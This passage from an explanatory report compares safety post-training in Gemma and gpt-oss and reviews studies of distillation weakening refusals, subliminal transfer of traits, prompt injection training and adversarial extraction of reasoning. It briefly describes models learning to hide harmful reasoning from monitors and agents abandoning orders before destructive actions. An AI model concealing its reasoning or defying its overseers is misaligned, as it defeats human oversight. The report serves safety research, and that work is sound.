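Google gives a much fuller account of safety training for its closed models. The 2025 report covers Gemini 2.0, the flagship generation behind Gemma 3, as well as Gemini 2.5. Google collects prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, some from people and some from other models. When Gemini breaks a policy or refuses a reasonable request, Google produces better answers for it to train on, partly with human editors and partly with a procedure loosely based on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to written principles.

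During reinforcement learning, Gemini's reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, which Gemma also uses, and from a "critic", a language model that grades answers against a rubric. Google can change the critic's standards by editing the rubric, without collecting new preferences. Google also builds training sets by having Gemini models attack the model under development, which produces thousands of informative examples an hour. For Gemini 2.5, it added training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email.

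None of the four Gemma reports describes a critic, training sets built from automated attacks, or training against prompt injection. Google may still have used them, since the reports are short and cover safety training in a few sentences. A critic's rubric would be especially easy to reuse because it is only text. The omission of prompt injection training matters more for Gemma 4 than for earlier versions. Google trained Gemma 4 to call outside functions, such as a train-booking service, and an assistant that can act on hidden instructions can do more damage than one that can only write.

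### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes post-training with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3. OpenAI believes these techniques gave gpt-oss a personality like ChatGPT's, but this claim about inherited behaviour does not cover safety.

For safety, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method it had introduced for its o-series models in 2024. The method is meant to teach a model the developer's safety policies and have it reason about them before it answers. In the original version, a reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so the new model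 has to learn to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a judge with access to the policy scores the new model's answers.

One advantage of this for an open model is that the policy ends up in the weights, so it doesn't have to be included in every prompt. But the method depends on good reasoning, and a smaller model might recall a policy correctly and still misapply it. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can also set its reasoning effort to low, which shortens the chain of thought and may leave less room to consider the policy. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model wrote the examples for gpt-oss. If it was o3 or o4-mini, the safety training was partly distillation from a flagship.

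OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by where they come from. System messages rank highest, followed by messages from the developer who builds an application, then those from the user. The model's own earlier messages and the output of tools, such as web pages it has opened, rank lowest. OpenAI collected examples in which system, developer and user messages conflict, and trained the model to obey the higher-ranking one. For instance, if the system message forbids the model to write "access granted" without a password, a user shouldn't be able to persuade the model to write it anyway. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss generally follows the hierarchy less well than o4-mini.

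When OpenAI runs a flagship model, it can write instructions that outrank everyone else's, but with gpt-oss the top rank belongs to whoever runs the model. Training a model to follow this hierarchy can help an honest company keep its users within limits, but it doesn't protect against a company or individual who writes a harmful system message.

The training format for Gemma's first three generations marked only the user's turns and the model's, so it had no system turn. Gemma 4's format adds one, but Google doesn't describe any training on conflicts between system and user instructions.

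### Leaving the chain of thought alone

As a safety measure, OpenAI chose not to directly reward or punish gpt-oss during training for what its chain of thought contained, even though a chain of thought can include harmful material. OpenAI's concern is that a model punished for "bad thoughts" may learn to hide them and misbehave anyway, in which case a developer monitoring its reasoning would see no signs of trouble.

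The model card doesn't explain how this fits with deliberative alignment, which in its original form trains a model on examples of reasoning about policy. The original method hides the reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI may mean only that stage when it refers to direct pressure.

The choice creates extra work for developers. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss's reasoning can include invented facts and language that doesn't meet the company's safety policies, and advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. Google doesn't disclose whether it trained Gemma 4's reasoning to be safe, so developers who want to monitor that reasoning don't know how far to trust it.

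### Do the content policies match?

Developers need a definition of harmful content for post-training, and a written policy is the easiest thing to reuse. Google publishes lists of prohibited content for both its closed and open model families.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 | Gemma 2 and 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Hate speech | Listed | Listed | Listed |
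| Harassment | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Dangerous content | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Sexually explicit content | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Medical advice against scientific or medical consensus | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Harmful personal information | Mentioned below the list | Listed | Not listed |

The core of the policy is the same throughout, which is good evidence that Google reused it. The differences are in the last two rows. The Gemma 2 and 3 policies cover the same areas as Gemini 2.5's, and Google describes them as being in line with Gemini's. For Gemma 4, Google instead refers to its AI principles and safety policies, and the list is shorter.

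The omission of personal information may matter little in practice, because Google still filters it out of Gemma 4's training data. The omission of medical advice is harder to explain. Google reports that the largest Gemma 4 model scored 61.3 per cent on a test of expert medical questions with images, so people may well ask it for medical help, yet Gemma 4's safety section doesn't mention medical advice. Google may have dropped the rule, moved it into another category or shortened the list. It may also have changed the policy for its closed models, since Gemma 4 is built from Gemini 3, not Gemini 2.5.

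OpenAI's model card states that gpt-oss follows OpenAI's safety policies by default and gives examples of prohibited content, such as hateful material and illicit advice. It has no separate list for open models, so it can't be used to make such a comparison.

Models trained under the same policy can behave differently. Google publishes one policy list for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, but found that Gemini 2.0 refused too many harmless requests and trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer. Google also gives Gemini two goals, to help the user wherever a safe answer exists and to assume good intent when it has to refuse. The Gemma reports contain no equivalent list, although Google writes that Gemma 4 keeps unjustified refusals low. Whether a prohibition on "dangerous content" covers a question about household chemicals depends heavily on the examples and the raters.

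### Why outsiders can't check how much was reused

The developers withhold those examples and ratings. Google hasn't published the post-training data or reward models for any generation of Gemma, and it doesn't name the teacher models or the larger models it used as judges. OpenAI hasn't published gpt-oss's safety examples or the graders that scored its answers. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a collection of prompts that once got past a flagship's safeguards, but naming a teacher model would carry much less risk.

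The remaining evidence is mostly claims of similarity. Google's published description of Gemma 3 would fit whether Google reused Gemini's safety examples and reward model or wrote new examples and collected new preferences by the same general procedure. The difference could matter a great deal, because Gemini's examples include corrections for failures that Google found over several generations, and a new set might miss some of them.

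Testing the finished models doesn't show whether Google reused its data either. If Gemma and Gemini refuse the same requests, Google may have reused the data or trained both models separately towards the same policy. If Gemma refuses less reliably, it may have had different training, or the same training may have worked less well on a smaller model.

A student model trained on another model's answers sometimes gives the teacher's name as its own, so this name can be a clue to the teacher. Google removes examples with "mistaken self-identification" from Gemma's post-training data. This is sensible because users should know which model they are talking to, but it also removes some of the evidence that could have identified the teacher. A developer could resolve most of the uncertainty by briefly disclosing which model was the teacher, what share of the safety examples came from the flagship,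 and whether both models had the same reward model.

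## Does a small model become safe by learning from a safe one?

Google trained Gemma 3 to match a larger model that could already answer requests, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss on safety examples written by a flagship model. Neither company has published a comparison of its student model's safety before and after such training. Other researchers have made this comparison with other pairs of models, and in several experiments the student model became easier to misuse.

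Most of these students had already been through safety training, so the experiments show whether distillation improves or damages existing refusals. Gemma 3 was a plain pre-trained model when its post-training began, so it had few refusals to damage. The results therefore apply more directly to a developer who distils into a finished open model than to Google's own procedure.

### Copying a closed model's refusals

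In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make open models safer in languages other than English. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, a small closed reasoning model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned three open models on its answers. OpenAI doesn't expose o1-mini's token probabilities, so the open models learned from text alone. The researchers then tested the models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data, and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

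| Model | Attack success rate before (%) | After training on all of o1-mini's answers (%) | After training on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The teacher rarely failed, yet no student improved when it trained on all the teacher's answers. Llama's rise in attack success rate is small enough to be chance, but the other two students' rises persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Gemma got worse in every group of languages, including Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, where the rate went from 2.9 to 16.9 per cent, so a poor grasp of rare languages can't fully explain its rise. Size gave only partial protection, as the rate still rose by 6.8 percentage points in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.9 in Qwen3-14B.

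The last column of the table suggests part of the cause. A language model classed about a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" answers, which are safe but come close to harmful material instead of flatly refusing. Examples include a careful discussion of controversial history or a tactful way out of an unsafe role play. When Zhang and colleagues removed these answers, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as before.

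These safety scores call for some caution, for two reasons. First, the judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to mark a reply as unsafe if it contained unsafe content or directly responded to the unsafe request, so a student that copied o1-mini's habit of engaging with a subject could be marked unsafe for a fairly mild reply. The effect is probably modest, since people marked 136 of 300 sampled replies as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. Second, the improvement from simple refusals could partly reflect excessive refusal, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The researchers tracked only one other ability, school mathematics, which fell by 4 to 9 points in every student, whichever answers it trained on.

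### Distilling on harmless tasks

Developers more often use distillation to make a small model more capable, with no safety aim. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested how this affects refusals. They used three teacher-student pairs, each from a single model family. In one pair, Gemma 2 9B was the teacher and Gemma 2 2B was the student. The training data was Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the training penalty was for departing from the reference answers and half was for departing from the teacher's token probabilities.

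The researchers varied only the prompt template used in training. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. In the plain condition, the student saw the same text without the markers. People use the finished models with a chat template, so the researchers tested all of them with one.

| Student | Test set | Attack success rate before (%) | After plain distillation (%) | After chat distillation (%) |
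|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Chat distillation made every student less safe on both sets, even though the data contained nothing harmful. It also increased usefulness more than distillation without the chat template did. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template, but only to 23.6 without it. Mixing the two formats kept most of that gain but only part of the safety. With half the examples in chat format, Gemma's overlap score was 29.6, and its SORRY-Bench rate was already 38.9 per cent.

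The damage seems to depend on whether the teacher's and student's templates match. Budathoki and colleagues, who also tested mismatched templates, concluded that the student's template is the main cause, but their results fit this explanation better. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 51.4 per cent when both models used the chat template, but 18.3 per cent when only the student did and 16.9 per cent when only the teacher did. For Llama on HarmBench, even matching plain templates did far more damage than either mismatched pair. The teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide when its template differs from the student's, in which case the mismatched students stayed safe because they learned less.

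Ordinary fine-tuning causes some of the safety loss in these experiments, and the teacher merely fails to prevent it. When the researchers fine-tuned the same students on the reference answers alone, in chat format, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate reached 53.2 per cent and Qwen's HarmBench rate reached 31.9 per cent, both slightly worse than with a teacher. Only Llama did much worse with distillation, with a HarmBench rate of 39.8 per cent against 22.5 per cent without a teacher.

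### Refusals in the student's own words

The same problem is worse in small reasoning models, because training them to reason can weaken their refusals, and restoring those refusals with more training can weaken their reasoning. The usual fix is to train the small model on safe reasoning and answers written by a larger one. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the small model write its own instead.

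ThinkSafe starts with a frozen copy of the student model. For each harmful prompt, the researchers add an instruction to refuse because the prompt is harmful, and the copy writes out its reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. The researchers use a separate safety classifier to discard unsafe answers, then train the student on the rest with the added instruction removed. The method relies on the student already being able to recognise harm, even when it would normally comply.

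The researchers compared ThinkSafe with several alternatives. SafeChain and STAR-1 are safety datasets from larger outside teachers, and STAR-1 consists of the best 1,000 examples of reasoning guided by a written policy. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse without any reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training data | HarmBench, harmful replies (%) | StrongReject, harmful replies (%) | WildJailbreak, harmful replies (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
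|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.7 | 36.1 | 51.1 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| DirectRefusal | 38.5 | 5.8 | 35.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| SafeChain | 47.3 | 57.5 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 37.4 | 7.7 | 46.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 28.7 | 9.6 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

SafeChain is meant to make models safer, but on StrongReject it raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's share of harmful replies from 8.3 to 41.2 per cent, and the problem wasn't limited to models of that size. STAR-1 did much better, so learning from an outside teacher doesn't always fail. DirectRefusal's 61.6 per cent shows how much damage the simple refusals in the o1-mini experiment might have done, which nobody measured.

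Lee and colleagues also applied ThinkSafe to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1. They again report substantial safety improvements with competitive reasoning, so the models evidently still had plenty of unsafe behaviour to correct after learning from R1.

Lee and colleagues explain the advantage of training a student on its own words with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a student complies with a harmful request 60 per cent of the time, refuses curtly 30 per cent of the time and refuses with an explanation 10 per cent of the time. Discarding the harmful answers leaves 75 per cent curt refusals and 25 per cent explained ones. The divergence of this target from the original student is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92, and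 no fully safe target can be closer. A teacher that explains 90 per cent of its refusals is just as safe, but its target has a divergence of about 1.87. The extra 0.95 comes from a change of style that adds no safety. That change may also disturb the student's other abilities, though the researchers caution that a small divergence doesn't guarantee a good model.

ThinkSafe and SafeChain use the same prompts, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of which model writes the training answers. But ThinkSafe also tells that model to refuse. Models trained on their own filtered answers, written without that instruction, were less safe than those trained with ThinkSafe, so the instruction accounts for some of ThinkSafe's safety gain. Giving SafeChain's teacher the same instruction would show how much of the difference between the two methods comes from the instruction.

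### Why the refusals weaken

A lack of harmful prompts in the training data can explain some of the losses, but not all. A student trained only on harmless requests practises complying and never refusing, which fits the results with Dolly. However, every prompt in the o1-mini data was an attempt to obtain something harmful, and the students trained on it got worse too.

Zhang and colleagues favour surface imitation as the explanation. O1-mini reasons about a request before answering, but the students saw only the answer. A student can easily learn to write "I can't help with that". Learning how much o1-mini will say in a delicate discussion is much harder, and a student that copies the tone without the judgement will say things o1-mini would not. The gain from removing boundary answers supports this explanation. However, showing the student the reasoning isn't enough to fix the problem, since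 SafeChain includes reasoning and still did harm.

ThinkSafe favours the explanation that the teacher's text doesn't match the student's own. Lee and colleagues found that the student's reasoning suffered even when the teacher was about the same size, which suggests that the gap in ability isn't the only problem. Their evidence on reasoning is more convincing than their evidence on refusals, where the added instruction confounds the comparison.

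Another possible explanation is overwriting, in which new training disturbs weights that earlier safety training had set. Budathoki and colleagues looked for this by averaging a model's internal activity over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and taking the difference as its "refusal direction". After plain distillation, this direction in Gemma was almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.99 to the original on a scale where 1 means identical. After chat distillation, the similarity was 0.53, and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts had halved. The plain and chat students were trained on the same text, so its content alone can't account for the difference. But overwriting is more a description of the damage than a separate cause, since either mismatched text or clumsy imitation could produce it.

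No experiment so far has varied all four factors in one model. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that a safe teacher doesn't protect a student's existing refusals, and that the choice of examples and their format can decide whether the student ends up safer or less safe. Distillation on token probabilities, which Google uses for Gemma, may be even more harmful than distillation on text. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous paper in which it damaged safety about 50 per cent more. On-policy methods, which train the student on text it generates itself, are a possible remedy.

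### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. The researchers take two copies of a model and give one, the teacher, a bias, for instance by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers. The researchers keep only plain lists of whole numbers below 1,000 and fine-tune the other copy, the student, on 30,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl far more often than before the fine-tuning.

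Hadley and Gultepe found the effect in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Some Llama students named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time. Cloud and colleagues had asked other language models to find the bias in the teacher's output, and the models couldn't, so a filter for harmful text would miss it too. Students can also drift towards related traits, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied teachers with favourite colours such as emerald.

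Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this, on the condition that teacher and student start from the same weights. Call the starting weights θ and the small change that gave the teacher its trait Δ. For any prompt, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student now takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether this movement agrees with the teacher's, multiply the two together:

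Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move at all, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher acquired its trait by a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, then moving in that direction also strengthens the trait in the student, or at least doesn't weaken it. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the student then has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait.

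The proof covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. Hadley and Gultepe offer the more intuitive explanation that every network contains accidental links, so making a model favour owls also makes it slightly more likely to produce certain numbers. Training a student with the same links on those numbers can then make it favour owls too. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The noise should drown out meaningful associations and create more accidental ones. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

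Sharing starting weights helps transfer but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small research models and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and in those runs the probability of the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. With the same starting weights but a different order of pre-training data, the figures were 47 per cent and 6 points. With different starting weights and a different order, they were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Pairs of different sizes or architectures also showed some transfer, typically about 2 points when it occurred.

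Tang and colleagues also tested distillation on token probabilities, using text that the student wrote. A few hundred distinct passages produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 did. But here much of the trait was visible in the probabilities. The teacher's ten most likely next words often included words related to its favourite animal, and the transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the calculation. A teacher's probabilities can thus carry a preference that neither a filter nor a human reader would find in the text.

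### How much weakened safety passes on

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from a harmless preference for owls to refusals. The researchers weakened the teacher's refusals by subtracting its refusal direction from its internal activity, at several strengths. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the weakened teacher's answers to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a control student on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. Finally, they tested every model on 100 harmful requests.

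| Strength of weakening | Llama-2-7B teacher, attack success rate (%) | Llama-2-7B student (%) | Qwen2.5-7B teacher (%) | Qwen2.5-7B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The transfer ratio is the student's loss of safety divided by the teacher's. At the greatest strength, Qwen's student was 54 points less safe than the control and its teacher was 88 points less safe than before, a ratio of 0.61. Llama's highest reliable ratio is 0.25, at strength 0.20. At strength 0.25, nearly a fifth of the teacher's outputs had degraded into poor text. Llama's student stayed safe until its teacher refused almost nothing, while Qwen's student became steadily less safe.

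The experiment doesn't prove that the whole effect is subliminal. A teacher without refusals may answer harmless questions in a more eager tone, and the student could copy that. König and colleagues also didn't test whether pushing the teacher in a random direction would do similar damage, a check they recommend for future work. They measured only the loss of safety. The theory applies equally to good traits, but none of these studies tested whether a safer teacher's harmless answers could strengthen a student's refusals.

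The control students trained on harmless text for three passes and lost almost none of their refusals, going from 1 to 2 per cent and from 4 to 6. An identical model wrote that text, so it was already in the students' own style. The students trained on Dolly learned from human answers and a different model's probabilities, and they lost far more. The two studies differ in models, tests and amount of data, but the contrast suggests that refusals are lost because the training material doesn't match the student, rather than because any further training removes them.

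### Where teacher and student share a start

A flagship and its open derivative don't normally meet the condition. Gemini and Gemma come from separate training runs, as do OpenAI's flagships and gpt-oss. If hidden transfer between them resembles that between Tang and colleagues' unmatched pairs, it is weak. A flagship is then unlikely to pass on a hidden flaw through unrelated text, but its good behavior also won't transfer unless the training data shows it.

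*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a realistic test in which a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was used to teach financial reasoning to American open models, including gpt-oss. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to China than on matched controls. The students improved at finance without picking up this censorship, which stayed at the level of the base model before this training. The researchers' company, CTGT, sells AI to financial firms and has an interest in the result, though it published its data and models.

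Within a family, the condition holds between an open model and any model trained from its weights, such as gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard. It would also hold for Gemma 3 if Google made the instruction-tuned teacher from the same pre-trained weights as the student, which is possible for the largest size but unlikely for the small ones. If a developer made its open model by cutting down the flagship, the two would match only partly, and the experiments with different sizes don't cover that case.

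The condition holds most often among models that outside developers make. Many Gemma variants, for example, began as identical copies. If someone removes the refusals from one copy and uses it to write harmless training data for another, they recreate the Llama and Qwen experiment, perhaps without knowing it.

### Distillation without permission

Outsiders can also distil a closed flagship by sending it requests through its API and training a model on the replies. OpenAI calls this adversarial distillation when it is systematic and unauthorised. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, presents it as both a safety problem and a property issue. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the argument in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026): the original model may refuse dangerous requests, but a model that copies only its abilities won't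 necessarily do so. Skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and help with biology can serve someone who wants to make a pathogen.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also warns that distillation can produce models with copied abilities but without "proportionally robust safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more cautiously in an issue brief that distillers may replicate core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

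OpenAI supports its case with an experiment on reasoning, which it shows to users of its flagship models only in summary. One of its most capable models, the teacher, carried out programming and defensive security tasks. Two student models started from the same model. One trained on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full text, and both then had a little reinforcement learning. With the largest allowance for reasoning, the full-text student scored 36.0 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the summary student scored 26.2. On a related test, SEC-bench Pro, the full-text student scored 38.4 and the summary student 30.6. With a small allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the summary student did better on ExploitBench, by 18.0 to 13.6.

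This is decent evidence that full reasoning transfers more ability, at least when the student can think at length. It isn't evidence about safeguards, because the tests measured how well the students attacked software, not whether they would refuse to. OpenAI could have tested for refusals by giving both students harmful requests. The experiments with o1-mini and Dolly lend the claim some indirect support. If researchers can fail to copy refusals even when they try, a company that copies only coding skill shouldn't expect to get refusals too. But those experiments concern the technique, which works the same way whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed. With or without permission, a developer can add its own safety training or neglect to.

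OpenAI also has a large commercial stake. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that open models from China offer many customers adequate performance at little or no cost. On the day it published its case, OpenAI brought in terms that forbid using its models' output to create, grade or select training data for models meant to replace its own. It supports stricter controls on chip exports and legislation that would let the US government sanction foreign distillers. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic had already led US officials to threaten sanctions against Chinese companies. Contract terms matter to developers partly because, as the newsletter article *distilling the arguments down* explains, US copyright law doesn't generally protect raw model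 output. OpenAI's commercial interest gives it a reason to make the safety argument whether or not the safeguards transfer, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Claims about who ran particular campaigns are also hard to check. In September, OpenAI said it had stopped an operation in which thousands of accounts moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and had the model transcribe it. The company linked a core group of the accounts to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link.

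Critics have objected to how Anthropic describes distillation and to how OpenAI tries to prevent it. *The distillation panic*, Interconnects' reply to an earlier Anthropic statement, calls the statement's wording clever because it presents distillation as a normal practice before introducing an illicit version in less detail. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that hidden reasoning makes flagships harder to supervise. A user who can read an agent's reasoning may notice that it has stopped following orders before it does something destructive. OpenAI's defences cut the success rate of attempts to extract earlier reasoning from 54.0 per cent in one recent model to 0.2 per cent in another, but they also discard the model's reasoning when an application edits the earlier conversation, which can raise costs and lower the quality of answers.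 The defences don't apply to gpt-oss, so anyone who runs it can read its full chain of thought and use that to train another model.

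## Can distillation be arranged so that safety lasts?

Most of the experiments so far tested students straight after distillation, and many of those students had become easier to misuse. A student that passes such a test may still lose its refusals once someone trains it on something else. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training each student on text it had written itself and by using a teacher that had been made safe from pre-training onward.

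### The off-policy and on-policy objectives

At position l in an answer, the student gives each possible next token v the probability p_l(v), and the teacher gives it q_l(v). Both models see the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities, a and b, is

KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_v a(v) × ln(a(v) / b(v))

It is zero when the two sets are equal, and otherwise its value depends on which set comes first. Shang and colleagues compared two training objectives:

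Off-policy: the average, over answers the teacher writes, of Σ_l KL(q_l ‖ p_l)

On-policy: the average, over answers the student writes, of Σ_l KL(p_l ‖ q_l)

If q is the teacher's distribution and p the student's, KL(q ‖ p) is the forward divergence and KL(p ‖ q) the reverse. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 98 per cent and "Sure" 2 per cent, while the student gives each 50 per cent. The forward divergence is about 0.60 and the reverse about 1.27. The reverse is larger because it weights each word by how often the student uses it, and this student often uses "Sure", which the teacher almost never would.

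Whether the teacher or the student writes the training answers probably matters more, because a careful teacher's text may contain few or none of the student's mistakes. In 1,000 answers, this teacher would begin with "Sure" about 20 times and the student about 500 times. Off-policy training, which uses the teacher's answers, can teach the student to say "Sure" less often, but it has only about 20 examples of what to do afterwards. On-policy training, which uses the student's own answers, has about 500. The extra examples should help safety last, because later training can make bad beginnings common again.

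Shang and colleagues show one such correction in how their student model answered a request for tools that collect email addresses. After 250 training steps, the student model apologised but still described some tools. By step 500, it apologised and recommended none.

The teacher's guidance can fail late in an answer that began unsafely, according to *EOPSA* (2026), which presents a method for safety training of reasoning models. The teacher is also a language model, so a long harmful passage makes it more likely to continue in a harmful way.

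The reverse divergence also has a weakness of its own, which Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, describe mathematically. At a given position, the push that training gives to token v's score is

Forward: q(v) − p(v)

Reverse: p(v) × [ln(q(v) / p(v)) + KL(p ‖ q)]

If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 90 per cent and the student gives it 0.1 per cent, the forward push is about 0.90 and the reverse push about 0.009. A student trained with the reverse divergence is therefore slow to learn a habit it hardly ever shows, such as refusal in a plain pre-trained model. An equal mixture of the two divergences largely avoids the problem. Shang and colleagues used the reverse divergence but at the same time trained their students on ordinary example answers, including refusals.

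### A teacher made safe in pre-training

The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, which Maini and colleagues pre-trained on rewritten harmful pages, refusals and moral education. The first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with the same tokenizer but ordinary pre-training. The student generated two answers to each prompt from SafeLM's safety data, and the objective compared the two models' probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. This distillation had a weight of 70 per cent in training, and the example answers, which kept the student useful, had the other 30 per cent.

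Shang and colleagues tested each model on four sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. They then fine-tuned each model on one pass through a set of school mathematics problems and repeated the tests.

| Model | Average attack success rate before mathematics training (%) | After (%) | Average on four ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after instruction tuning | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
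| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

Mathematics training raised the attack success rate by 11.58 points in the ordinary model and by only 0.64 in SafeLM, the teacher. The difference, 10.94 points, is the teacher's robustness advantage. The on-policy student's rate rose by 5.00 points, 6.58 less than the ordinary model's, so the student recovered about 60 per cent of that advantage (6.58 / 10.94).

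Neither the teacher nor the on-policy method alone was enough to make safety last. The off-policy student trained on SafeLM was at first almost as safe as its teacher, but it ended up slightly less safe than the model with ordinary safety training. A developer that tested only before release would have seen little difference between the off-policy and on-policy students.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because the two methods also used different divergences. Training an on-policy student with the forward divergence would separate the two effects. The results also have no error ranges, and the TDC scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests a set of about 50 requests. Still, after mathematics training, the on-policy student had the lowest attack success rate of the four students on every set, so the overall result doesn't depend on any single set.

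SafeLM is a poor model for most purposes. It scored 26.6 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25. Some of its safety may come from knowing too little to write a useful harmful answer. The on-policy student is better evidence that safety can last, because it was as capable as the ordinary model and still much harder to make unsafe.

Shang and colleagues also took places where the untrained SmolLM2 had written a harmful word and measured how much each kind of training lowered that word's probability. On-policy distillation lowered it nearly as much as SafeLM's own training did, while ordinary safety training had little effect. However, they show only five words, which they chose because both SafeLM and the on-policy student suppressed them strongly, so the results illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

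### When the tokenizers differ

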